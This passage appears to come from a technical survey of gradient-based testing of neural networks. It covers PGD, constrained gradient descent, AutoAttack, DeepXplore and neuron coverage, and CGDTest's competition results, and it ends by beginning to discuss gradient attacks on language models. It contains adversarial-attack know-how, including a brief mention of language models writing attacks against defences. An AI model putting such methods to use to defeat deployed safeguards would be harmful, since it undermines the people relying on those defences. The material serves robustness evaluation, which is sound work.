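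From (0.1, 0.6), CGD moves to (−0.15, 0.85) and then to (−0.15, 1.10), where it stops. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ would increase f, but the constraint gradient is equal and opposite to the classification gradient, so the two cancel. PGD also failed from this starting point but ended at an allowed input, whereas CGD's endpoint is not allowed and so could not be a counterexample whatever the value of f. If the classification gradient had been stronger than the constraint gradient, the search would have moved even further from the allowed inputs.

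PGD has a different weakness, which is that it requires a way to compute the projection. This is trivial for an L-infinity ball, but the flow property would require finding the nearest image whose local distortion stays below a limit, and there is no comparably simple rule for that. CGD needs only a differentiable constraint loss.

CGD can also cross ranges of values that the property forbids. Suppose a property allows a pixel to be either below 0.2 or above 0.8. When PGD takes a small step from 0.19 to 0.25, the projection returns the pixel to 0.2, and every further attempt ends the same way. CGD could move the pixel through the forbidden range if the classification gradient were strong enough. CGD therefore suits constraints whose allowed regions have complicated shapes, while PGD is the safer choice when clipping is enough.

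### AutoAttack

A tester who uses PGD must choose a step size, a loss and a number of restarts. Poor choices leave counterexamples undiscovered, which makes the network look more robust than it is. This was a common problem in research on defences, where the people testing a defence had usually built it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four searches that needs no tuning.

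They first changed the step size. A fixed step can fail, as the two-input example shows when the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8 is restored and the search takes signed steps of 0.2 from (0.5, 0.5). The search visits (0.7, 0.3), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0). It then alternates forever between (0.9, 0), where the sum is too high, and (0.7, 0), where f is too low. The counterexamples lie between these two points. A step of 0.1 from either point would reach (0.8, 0), which meets both conditions.

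Auto-PGD, the method inside AutoAttack, adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on, at shrinking intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss, or if the step size has stayed the same and the best result has not improved. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. The search covers the ball broadly at first and later concentrates on a promising area. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, which carries part of each move over into the next.

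The second change was to the loss. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose a network's three highest scores are 10, 8 and 5. Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but the probability of the second label falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The computer rounds this to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead the search even though counterexamples exist.

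Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, divides the lead of the correct label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

(s_y − maxⱼ sⱼ) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎)

Here s_y is the score of the correct label, j runs over the other labels, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the ratio is 2/5 = 0.4 before and after the multiplication. The plain score difference used for the handwritten 7 did almost as well as the ratio on average. But on one network, the search failed to find a counterexample for 21 percentage points more of the images with the difference than with the ratio. The ratio was never worse by more than five points.

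The full ensemble contains four searches:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the ratio that aims at one wrong label at a time, for nine labels.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients at all.

Researchers usually report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which none of the four searches finds a counterexample. This figure is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, because a better search might find counterexamples that these four missed.

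Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks from published defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of it.

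Much of this success came from using different kinds of search. Each of the four searches was weaker than the best one on some network, by as much as 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 70 for Square Attack. Even so, Square Attack was the strongest of the four on nearly all the MNIST networks, including the one that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD. Both versions of Auto-PGD left that network with a robust accuracy of 90.57%, and Square Attack reduced this to 88.56%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of their other network from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. PGD had therefore missed some counterexamples on these networks, but not very many, which fits the conjecture that it comes close to the best a gradient search can do.

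The gap is larger in other comparisons. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack became a standard largely because it needs no tuning, which lets different groups compare their results. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, adopted it and still used it in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein proposed it only as a "minimal test" for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

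### Faster and stronger searches since AutoAttack

The main complaint about AutoAttack is that it is slow. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, count 4,900 steps in AutoAttack and propose a single search that comes close to its results in about 3% of the time. The search's loss is the probability of the correct label minus that of the most probable wrong label. When they added one version of Auto-PGD, the two searches together beat AutoAttack on all 29 leading RobustBench networks they tried, by at most 0.15 percentage points, in a quarter of the time.

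Combining 17 searches against ten CIFAR-10 networks lowered robust accuracy by 0.99 points compared with AutoAttack on one network and by less than 0.2 points on each of the other nine. For networks of this kind, stronger gradient searches now find few counterexamples that AutoAttack misses. Few may remain, or the 17 searches, most of them variants of PGD, may miss the same ones.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack's score measures how close it came to the smallest successful changes that any of the attacks found, with 100% as the maximum. For the L-infinity ball, a version of Auto-PGD came first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 97.6% and 99.2%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

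The comparison also showed that results depend heavily on software details. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code, which used cross-entropy by default, scored 39.1%, while another library's version, which used the difference of logits ratio, scored 97%. In a test with a different measure of distance, a third library's version scored 26% and the original about 91%. The third library made five random starts instead of one, which used up the computing allowance before the search could look for smaller changes.

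Tests called AutoAttack can differ. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40. Its robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the RobustBench ranking. This difference is small, but larger than most of the gains Xie and colleagues reported over AutoAttack.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats an older criticism that AutoAttack changes images in ways that are easy to detect, and that its results depend on image resolution. Ease of detection matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but it doesn't affect whether an image is a counterexample, because the property being tested limits only the size of the change. A tester who objects to visible changes can choose a smaller ball or a different measure of distance.

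New single attacks continue to appear. *SDM* (2026) reports one with higher success rates than earlier methods for a similar amount of computation. Another approach is to adapt the search to each defence, as human experts do when a fixed set of attacks fails. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models can do this. The model receives a defence's source code and 1,000 images to attack. It did best when told to write a standard attack such as PGD, run it against the defence, and revise the code based on the results.

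## Searching for disagreement and for unexercised neurons

The searches described so far need a written property or a correctly labelled input. A robustness test can reuse the original label because its changes are too small to turn a 7 into another digit. If a tester darkens a photograph heavily or covers part of it, the old label may no longer apply, and somebody has to check each new image. Checking a label can be slow, since even a security expert may have to run a suspicious file to find out what it does.

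Software engineers avoid this problem with differential testing. They give the same input to several programs that should do the same job, such as two C compilers, and look for different results. If the input has one right answer and two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to neural networks and used input gradients to find the disagreements. The property being tested is then that all the networks give the same label.

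### How DeepXplore searches

DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled seed input that all the networks label the same way. It chooses one network at random and tries to change that network's answer without changing the others'. It also chooses a neuron, meaning a single unit of a network, that no earlier test has activated, and tries to activate it. Gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the direction reversed, raises the following objective:

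Σₖ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

The label that the networks all predicted is c, and F(x)[c] is the probability a network assigns to c. The chosen network is j, and the sum runs over all the others. The output of the inactive neuron is fₙ(x), and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each aim.

Suppose three networks give the label "7" probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, and DeepXplore chooses the third. With λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1 and a neuron output of 0, the objective is 0.95. Some steps later, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, and the neuron's output 0.5, which raises the objective to 1.7. The third network must then give one of the other nine digits a higher probability than "7", so DeepXplore saves the image and moves on to another seed.

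Before each step, DeepXplore modifies the gradient so that the input stays realistic. Pei and colleagues call these rules domain constraints:

- **Lighting:** every pixel changes by the same amount, and the average of the gradient determines whether the image gets brighter or darker.
- **Occlusion:** only the pixels inside one small rectangle change, as if something were blocking part of the camera.
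- **Dirt:** several tiny patches get darker, like specks on a lens.
- **Android apps:** the search may add entries to the manifest, a file that lists an app's permissions and components, but may not remove any, so that the app keeps working.

These constraints allow much larger changes than a typical L-infinity ball does. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

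The last term of the objective is meant to raise neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. This measure is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is almost useless for neural networks, because nearly every input runs the same code. Ten random inputs ran every line of code for all 15 networks that Pei and colleagues tested, but activated at most 34% of any network's neurons at a threshold of 0.75, and at most 1.5% for the ImageNet networks.

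### What it found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, using a laptop with a graphics card. They counted neurons, not parameters, so the parameter figures below are estimates from the networks' architectures.

| Networks | Parameters | Differences found from 2,000 seeds | Average time to first difference, at the best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits: LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | About 0.1 million or fewer each | 1,073; 1,968; 827 | 0.19 s |
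| ImageNet photographs: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 138, 144 and 25 million | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 | 1.06 s |
| Driving: three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | Not reported | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 | 0.50 s |
| PDF malware: two, three or four hidden layers | 0.07, 0.11 and 0.15 million | 1,103; 789; 1,253 | 0.16 s |
| Android malware: three networks | 109, 27 and 109 million | 2,000 each | 7.65 s |

Two of the three ImageNet networks had more than 100 million parameters. One layer of VGG-16 alone has 102.8 million weights, because it connects 25,088 values to 4,096 units. Two of the Android networks also exceeded 100 million parameters if all 545,333 recorded app features served as inputs, although they had only two hidden layers.

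On ImageNet, using the smallest step size raised the average time to the first difference from 1.06 to 9.3 seconds. Pei and colleagues summarize the speed as one test within a second on average, which fits the three groups of smaller networks better than the other two.

The ImageNet result is weaker evidence for gradient search than it appears from the table. Apart from some illustrations, the image experiments used only the lighting constraint, so the search could do little more than brighten or darken each photograph. Trying each brightness in turn would find much the same images without a gradient. The experiment still shows that a 2017 laptop could compute input gradients for networks of this size, and that the three networks often classified the same photograph differently.

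Disagreements become harder to find as the networks become more alike. Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1 with slightly altered copies. The search took about 70 steps on average when a copy had one extra filter per layer, and 616 when the training sets differed by 100 of 60,000 images. When the training sets differed by one image, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

Differential testing also misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues think shared mistakes are unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. But their three ImageNet classifiers were all trained on the same photographs, so shared mistakes are plausible. Differential testing also requires several networks, which is a drawback when training one is expensive. DLFuzz, a later tool that Nagisetty and colleagues compared with CGDTest, keeps the coverage goal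 but needs only one network.

### Linear programming or gradients

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) sets stricter coverage goals, based on a rule for testing aircraft software. The rule requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For instance, if an alarm should sound when either of two sensors detects smoke, a tester must show that each sensor can set it off alone.

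Sun and colleagues define coverage criteria for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, requires two inputs such that changing from one to the other switches the earlier neuron on or off, switches no other neuron in its layer, and also switches the later neuron. Three related criteria replace one or both of the switches with a large change in value.

Sun and colleagues generated such inputs in two ways. One uses linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. A network is linear once the on/off state of every ReLU is fixed, so they took the states from a real input, encoded only the part of the network they needed, and used a solver to find the nearest input that met the goal. Each call took 0.49 to 0.94 seconds on a laptop. They tested this on ten MNIST networks with 152 to 378 hidden units, which means fewer than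 90,000 parameters each. The method met 87% to 100% of the sign-sign goals. Of the resulting input pairs, 6% to 19% were adversarial examples, meaning the two inputs were close together but got different labels.

The other method is a gradient search that starts with a real input and a second one nearby. If neurons outside the chosen pair have switched when they shouldn't have, it moves the second input back towards the first by following the gradient downwards. Otherwise it moves the second input up the gradient. It uses the gradient of the network's output, not of the two neurons, so it works only if a suitable input happens to lie along its path.

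Sun and colleagues used the gradient search on a CIFAR-10 network and on VGG-16. On the CIFAR-10 network, it reached more than 90% of the sign-sign goals. For VGG-16, they grouped neurons into sets and sampled 2,000 pairs of sets. They had to sample because the largest layer alone has over 100 million pairs of single neurons. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the tests were adversarial examples, depending on the size of the sets.

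The linear programs were therefore usable at tens of thousands of parameters and the gradient search at 138 million. But Sun and colleagues did not run both methods on the same network, so the experiments do not show where linear programming stops being practical. They argue that the size of network it can handle depends on the solver, and that applying it to networks with millions of neurons would be difficult.

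### Is neuron coverage a good guide to faults?

The two-input network from earlier sections shows why coverage can mislead. It has two ReLUs, and its developer wants f to stay below 1.5 whenever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8. The test (0.5, 0.75) switches on both ReLUs, so it achieves 100% neuron coverage, but f is only 0.5. The counterexample (0.78, 0) switches on only one of them, so adding it to the tests would not raise coverage. Coverage measures whether each neuron has been active in any test, whereas a network's behaviour depends on which neurons are active together and how strongly.

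*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised an early objection to the evidence for coverage. It argued that high-coverage tests had found faults mainly because the tests came from adversarial searches, and that the coverage itself may have contributed little.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether coverage correlates with an attack's success rate. To raise coverage, they added a term rewarding even activation across a layer to PGD and another gradient attack. They generated 2,095 sets of 100 tests for eight networks. Of 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only two were strongly positive (at least 0.7). As they increased the weight of the coverage term, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%.

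Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural, and it could skew the network's answers toward some classes. On MNIST, images of 8s usually activate the most neurons. When Harel-Canada and colleagues raised the coverage of a set with equal numbers of each digit by about 40%, the network labelled 45% of the resulting images as 8s.

These results are strong evidence against using coverage as a search objective, but weaker evidence against coverage in general. Any extra term in the objective competes with the attack for the same small changes to the image, so some loss of success is expected. The threshold for support was also high. Five of the eight correlations for ResNet56 were between 0.5 and 0.6, and none of the five counted as support. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they have not shown coverage to be useless.

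They also examined tests from DeepXplore and found no strong correlation in its favour. Many of the driving images from DeepXplore and a related tool had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles. Repeated brightening can produce such images, and because they no longer show the road, a network's response to them can't be judged right or wrong.

DeepXplore's evidence that coverage helps is modest. On MNIST, including the coverage term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of differences by 10% to 14%. The generated images were 7% to 30% further from their seeds, which Pei and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. But this distance doesn't measure how much the generated images differ from one another, and under the lighting constraint it mainly reflects how much brighter or darker the images became.

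The definition of a neuron varies between papers. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in their DAVE-2 network, while Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669. The difference probably comes from convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. A filter can count as one neuron or as a separate neuron at every position.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided tests with ordinary gradient attacks in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They found the coverage-guided method less effective, according to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

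### Newer measures of coverage

One response was to measure coverage differently. Some criteria divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) recommends combining such measures with others that do not depend on the network's structure.

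Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set tests the network at least as well.

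As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues ignored tests that don't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that reordering the same tests could lower the score by 10.42% on a version of VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score on every network they tried. The score has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

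Kim and colleagues nevertheless defend the idea of coverage. They question Yuan and colleagues' assumption that a set of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than ordinary test images, because coverage is not the same as the ability to find faults. A set of only unusual cases might expose many faults while leaving ordinary behaviour untested. This argument reasonably supports using coverage to check what a test set has left out, but it gives little reason to add a coverage term to a gradient search.

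### Transformers

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. Coverage-guided gradient search does not seem to have carried over to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues describe neuron coverage for transformers as largely unexplored. They tested seven coverage measures on six models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters, but they did not use gradients, and they used coverage only to choose among ways of altering a text. They left out Gerasimou and colleagues' measure because it requires passing information backwards through the layers, which they consider impractical in many testing situations.

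Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. Using coverage as a guide produced slightly more adversarial examples, 4.56% more according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% more according to its introduction. Coverage worked better as a measure of variety, rising as the categories became more balanced in 30 of 33 configurations.

Another approach measures the variety of the tests themselves. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) evolves a population of 20 prompts for two hours, guided by a score for each of the model's answers. The search needs no gradients, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret, such as GPT-5.

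Gradient-based testing can still search for disagreement. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts on which a language model with about 7 billion parameters behaves differently at two levels of numerical precision, so they did not need a second trained network.

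## What was measured on image classifiers with over 100 million parameters

Nagisetty and colleagues state that CGDTest scales to real-world networks with up to 138 million parameters. DeepXplore had computed input gradients for the slightly larger VGG-19 on a laptop six years earlier, so this size was not a record in 2023. But Nagisetty and colleagues also gave gradient searches, solvers and bound-propagation tools the same problems and the same time limit, which tests more directly whether gradient search scales better than proof-based methods.

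### VGG-16 as a test subject

The network with 138 million parameters is almost certainly VGG-16, one of the ImageNet classifiers that DeepXplore tested. It has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before. The fully connected layers contain about 124 million of the weights.

How hard a network is for a solver depends more on the number of ReLUs than on the number of parameters, because each ReLU can double the number of cases to check. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) count 13.6 million neurons in VGG-16 and at most 373,000 in any other network scored that year.

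The input is also large, at 150,528 numbers per photograph. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all of them, but some gradient-free searches cannot handle that many. For example, SobolBox, which entered the 2026 competition, spreads sample points evenly over the allowed inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that it returns "unknown" whenever more than 21,201 input values can vary.

VGG-16 was still the largest network in the competition in 2026. Researchers in other fields consider it modest. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), a hardware security study, calls it a popular choice where computing resources are limited.

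### The comparison of 2023

Nagisetty and colleagues used networks with 6,000 to 138 million parameters, taking some from VNN-COMP and training others themselves. For each network they picked 25 test images at random and gave every tool 600 seconds per image. All the tools ran on a four-core machine with 16 GB of memory and an Intel i5-4300U, a low-power laptop processor.

Each tool received a PAR2 ("penalised average runtime") score, although the published figures are totals. A tool that solves a problem in 30 seconds adds 30 to its score, and a tool that fails adds twice the time limit, here 1,200, so lower scores are better. A tool can solve a problem either by finding a counterexample or by proving that none exists.

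The table shows the scores for some of the tools on three of the properties described earlier. A dash means that the tool could not test for that property.

| Tool | Method | L-infinity ball | Disguised | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Four searches, three with gradients | 17,459 | – | – |
| CGDTest | Gradient search | 18,476 | 143,011 | 45,171 |
| FGSM | One gradient step | 43,221 | – | – |
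| Crown-IBP | Bound propagation | 585,099 | 606,400 | – |
| Marabou | Solver | 703,057 | 728,377 | – |
| Genetic algorithm | Evolves inputs without gradients | 703,212 | 735,509 | 761,187 |
| Random fuzzing | Random changes | 734,822 | 780,000 | 780,000 |

For the L-infinity ball, AutoAttack scored slightly better than CGDTest, and both scored far lower (lower is better) than Marabou, a solver from the group behind Reluplex. For the flow property, CGDTest had the best score, and the next-best tool's score was almost 17 times as high. Nagisetty and colleagues say the verifiers did well on the smaller networks but failed to scale to the larger ones.

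### What the totals reveal about the largest network

Nagisetty and colleagues report each score only as a total over all the networks, and they never name VGG-16. Their appendices explain the properties and losses but add no measurements. The totals still give some information about the largest network.

Random fuzzing scored exactly 780,000 on two of the properties. Each failure added 1,200 to the score, so there were 650 problems and random fuzzing failed on all of them. At 25 images per network, that is 26 networks. On the L-infinity ball, CGDTest can have failed at most 15 times, because 16 failures would have added 19,200, which is more than its total score. So it must have succeeded on at least 10 of the 25 images for every network, including the largest. By the same reasoning, AutoAttack succeeded on at least 11. This is good evidence that gradient searches can find counterexamples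 in a network of this size, even on a laptop processor.

By the same calculation, CGDTest's scores allow up to 37 failures for the flow property and up to 119 for the disguised one. For either property, it could therefore have failed on all 25 images for the largest network. The study doesn't establish that CGDTest can test networks with 138 million parameters for its richer properties, which are its main advantage over AutoAttack.

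The L-infinity problems were also easy. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, solved at least 614 of the 650. The study states two different radii for the ball, 0.2 and 0.02. If 0.2 is right, the ball's size may be one reason for the success, since tests of robust classifiers often use 8/255, or about 0.03. FGSM's success would be more surprising with a radius of 0.02.

For the flow property, CGDTest was compared with only two other methods, neither of which used gradients. The genetic algorithm solved between 16 and 31 of the 650 problems. CGDTest's large lead is therefore evidence that gradients help, but not that CGDTest is better than other gradient methods. The study left out two obvious comparisons, DL2 for the flow property and DNNF for the disguised property.

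### Weak hardware for the verifiers

Marabou solved between 65 and 128 of the L-infinity problems. This is a poor result, but it ran on a laptop processor without a graphics card, which is not well suited to running a verifier. The three best tools in the 2022 competition all ran on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel.

Nagisetty and colleagues also ran CGDTest on problems from the 2021 competition, using the organisers' cloud machines. It came fifth of 13 tools, with a PAR2 score of 11,009. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 7,373. It combines bound propagation on a GPU with a method for splitting hard problems into easier ones. Marabou scored 12,851, which was 17% higher than CGDTest's score. In the laptop study, Marabou's score had been 38 times as high as CGDTest's.

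Better hardware cannot explain the whole change, because the problems differed as well as the machines, and the comparison covered only problems that CGDTest supported. Still, the laptop scores are not a general measure of how far gradient testing is ahead of verification.

### The text experiment

Nagisetty and colleagues also tested a classifier that decides whether a tweet is offensive. It consists only of the last layers of BERT, a language model with more than 110 million parameters, and has around 100,000 parameters itself, so this was not a second test above 100 million. CGDTest searched over a numerical encoding of the text.

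CGDTest changed the classifier's answer for 73 of 100 tweets, and the best of five specialised tools did so for 74. If the time limit was again 600 seconds, the PAR2 scores imply CGDTest took about 3 seconds per success and the other tool about 29. This supports the claim that gradient search is fast, but not that it scales to larger networks, because the network was smaller than many of the image classifiers.

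### Fifth place in the 2022 competition

In VNN-COMP 2022, CGDTest came fifth of eleven tools with 408.4 points. α,β-CROWN won again with 1,274.9. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, plus up to two more for speed, and lost 100 for a wrong one. The organisers then rescaled the totals for each set of problems so that the best tool received 100, and counted negative totals as zero.

How much this ranking means depends on what CGDTest does when a search fails, and the descriptions conflict. Nagisetty and colleagues say that it returns "incomplete". According to the abstract of Pan's report, it returns "unsatisfiable", which in this competition means that no counterexample exists. Pan explains in the chapter on limitations that the tool was designed to return "incomplete", and that the team added "unsatisfiable" for the competition as an unproved guess based on a loss threshold. The team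 set the threshold separately for each set of problems, and the tool answered "unknown" when the lowest loss was below it but not zero.

CGDTest earned most of its points by guessing that no counterexample existed. Müller and colleagues credit it with 405 correct answers, of which 304 were such guesses. The organisers could show that a guess was wrong only if another tool produced a counterexample. About 366 of CGDTest's 408 points came from four sets of image classifiers, for which it received credit for 214 guesses and 16 counterexamples.

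One of these sets consisted of 72 problems in which the brightness of a photograph varies smoothly across the image. CGDTest answered "unsatisfiable" to all 72 and was wrong once. It came second with 99.3 points, though a program that always printed "unsatisfiable" without analyzing the network would have been just as accurate.

In another of the four sets, the largest classifier had 31.6 million parameters. The team that proposed these problems had already removed every image for which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts found a counterexample, so a guess that no counterexample existed was likely to be right. CGDTest received credit for 95 such guesses and was wrong three times, while α,β-CROWN proved 69 properties. Nobody knows whether all of the other credited guesses were correct.

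Across the scored problems, CGDTest gave 41 wrong answers, and no other tool gave more than five. It found 101 counterexamples, while VeriNet found 228, the most of any tool. The purpose of a testing tool is to find counterexamples, and a ranking based on that alone would have put CGDTest eighth. Its fifth place is therefore weak evidence for gradient search, and mostly reflects well-chosen thresholds and a scoring system built on the assumption that tools would claim only what they could prove.

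### Separate results for VGG-16

The competition also has a separate result for VGG-16, which the 2023 study lacks. The 18 problems ranged from one in which a single pixel could change to one in which more than 95,000 of the input values could.

| Tool | Proofs that no counterexample exists | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| MN-BaB | 5 | 1 | 0 |
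| VeriNet | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| CGDTest | 0 | 2 | 4 |

CGDTest found two counterexamples. The first took it 644 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. All four verifiers also found that one, in 7 to 29 seconds, and the slowest of them, nnenum, did not use a GPU either. The second took CGDTest 642 seconds, and no other tool gave any answer to that problem.

The second counterexample is the best single result for gradient testing in this comparison, because the search settled a problem on a 138-million-parameter network that four verifiers could not. But verifiers settled most of the other problems in 2022, well before the proofs of 2026. The claim that only testing works on networks this large was already too strong when Nagisetty and colleagues published their study.

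The four wrong answers are harder to explain. Müller and colleagues say that CGDTest often claimed that a property held when it didn't, but on VGG-16 it made the opposite error. Other tools had proved that these four problems had no counterexample, so CGDTest must have reported counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. A gradient search should never make this mistake if it tests its final input on the real network. Pan mentions that the team had to fix bugs in the program that converted the competition's network files, so conversion errors are a possible cause, as is rounding. A counterexample is reliable only after somebody has run it through the original network.

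The running times also fit poorly with the laptop study. In that study, CGDTest must have solved at least 10 problems on the largest network within 600 seconds each, on a far slower machine. The laptop problems may have been much easier, since every pixel could change and the radius may have been as large as 0.2. The team had also rewritten the tool for the competition with a different software library. Speeds from one study therefore can't be used to predict speeds in the other.

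By 2026, the competition's VGG-16 problems included some in which all 150,528 input values could change. Gradient search had also become a routine first step for some verifiers. For example, one of the organisers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline that runs PGD first and tries to prove the property by bound propagation only if PGD finds no counterexample.

### Gradient tests of vision models in 2025 and 2026

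More recent studies routinely run gradient searches on networks like VGG-16. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), which compares ways of making classifiers robust, used VGG-16 because it was smaller than the networks in earlier work and fitted the computing budget. To select the best version of each classifier, the study ran 20 steps of PGD with a radius of 8/255 on 1,024 images.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) ran PGD on a VGG-16 for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each search took 10 steps of 2/255 from one random starting point. The study ran the attack at radii of 4/255 and 8/255, for a total of a million forward and backward passes. The aim was to find out whether images that fool VGG-16 also fool classifiers of a different kind, so VGG-16 was only the source of the adversarial images.

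Both of these studies used CIFAR-10, where a network called VGG-16 may have far fewer than the usual 138 million parameters. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so the convolutional layers can pass on 512 values instead of 25,088. The first fully connected layer then needs about 2 million weights instead of 103 million, and the whole network has about 34 million. Some software copies values to keep the original layer sizes, while many versions for small images are even smaller. Each study is evidence about networks with over 100 million parameters only if the version it used was that large.

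The success rate depends on the attack as well as the network. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports attacks on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, an image transformer with about 86 million parameters. With a radius of 8/255, PGD changed the label of 95% of the images that VGG-16 had classified correctly and 89% of those the transformer had. The basic iterative method, which takes the same kind of signed steps but normally starts from the original image, changed 84% and 68%. A tester who used only this weaker attack would have seen the transformer withstand 32% of attacks rather than 11%.

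*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) applied PGD to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The search used only the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers. It tried to maximize the mean squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the altered and original images. This method doesn't need a correct label, but it must start from a random point because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the original image.

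The study used five levels of severity, ranging from 100 steps with a radius of 1/255 to 500 steps with a radius of 8/255. Unlike the searches for a changed label, this one has no clear point of success. A large change in the encoder's output might not affect the model's answer, so the researchers still had to test the altered images on the full model.

These searches are shorter than those researchers can run on small networks. To prepare problems for VNN-COMP, the α,β-CROWN team attacked image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. That allows up to 100,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 10 in the study that attacked the CIFAR-10 training set and at most 500 for the vision encoders. A failed search on one of the larger models is much weaker evidence of robustness because the tester has tried far fewer inputs.

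## Testing language models, whose inputs are discrete

The searches described so far rely on small changes to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. A tester can't adjust a word gradually in this way. To test a language model with gradients, the tester must either convert numerical changes into changes of text or use inputs that don't correspond to any text.

### Why a gradient step ends between tokens

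A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies range from about 30,000 tokens to more than 200,000. The first layer looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so one backward pass computes how the loss would change if an embedding changed slightly. But the table holds only one embedding per token, and the points between these embeddings do not correspond to any text.

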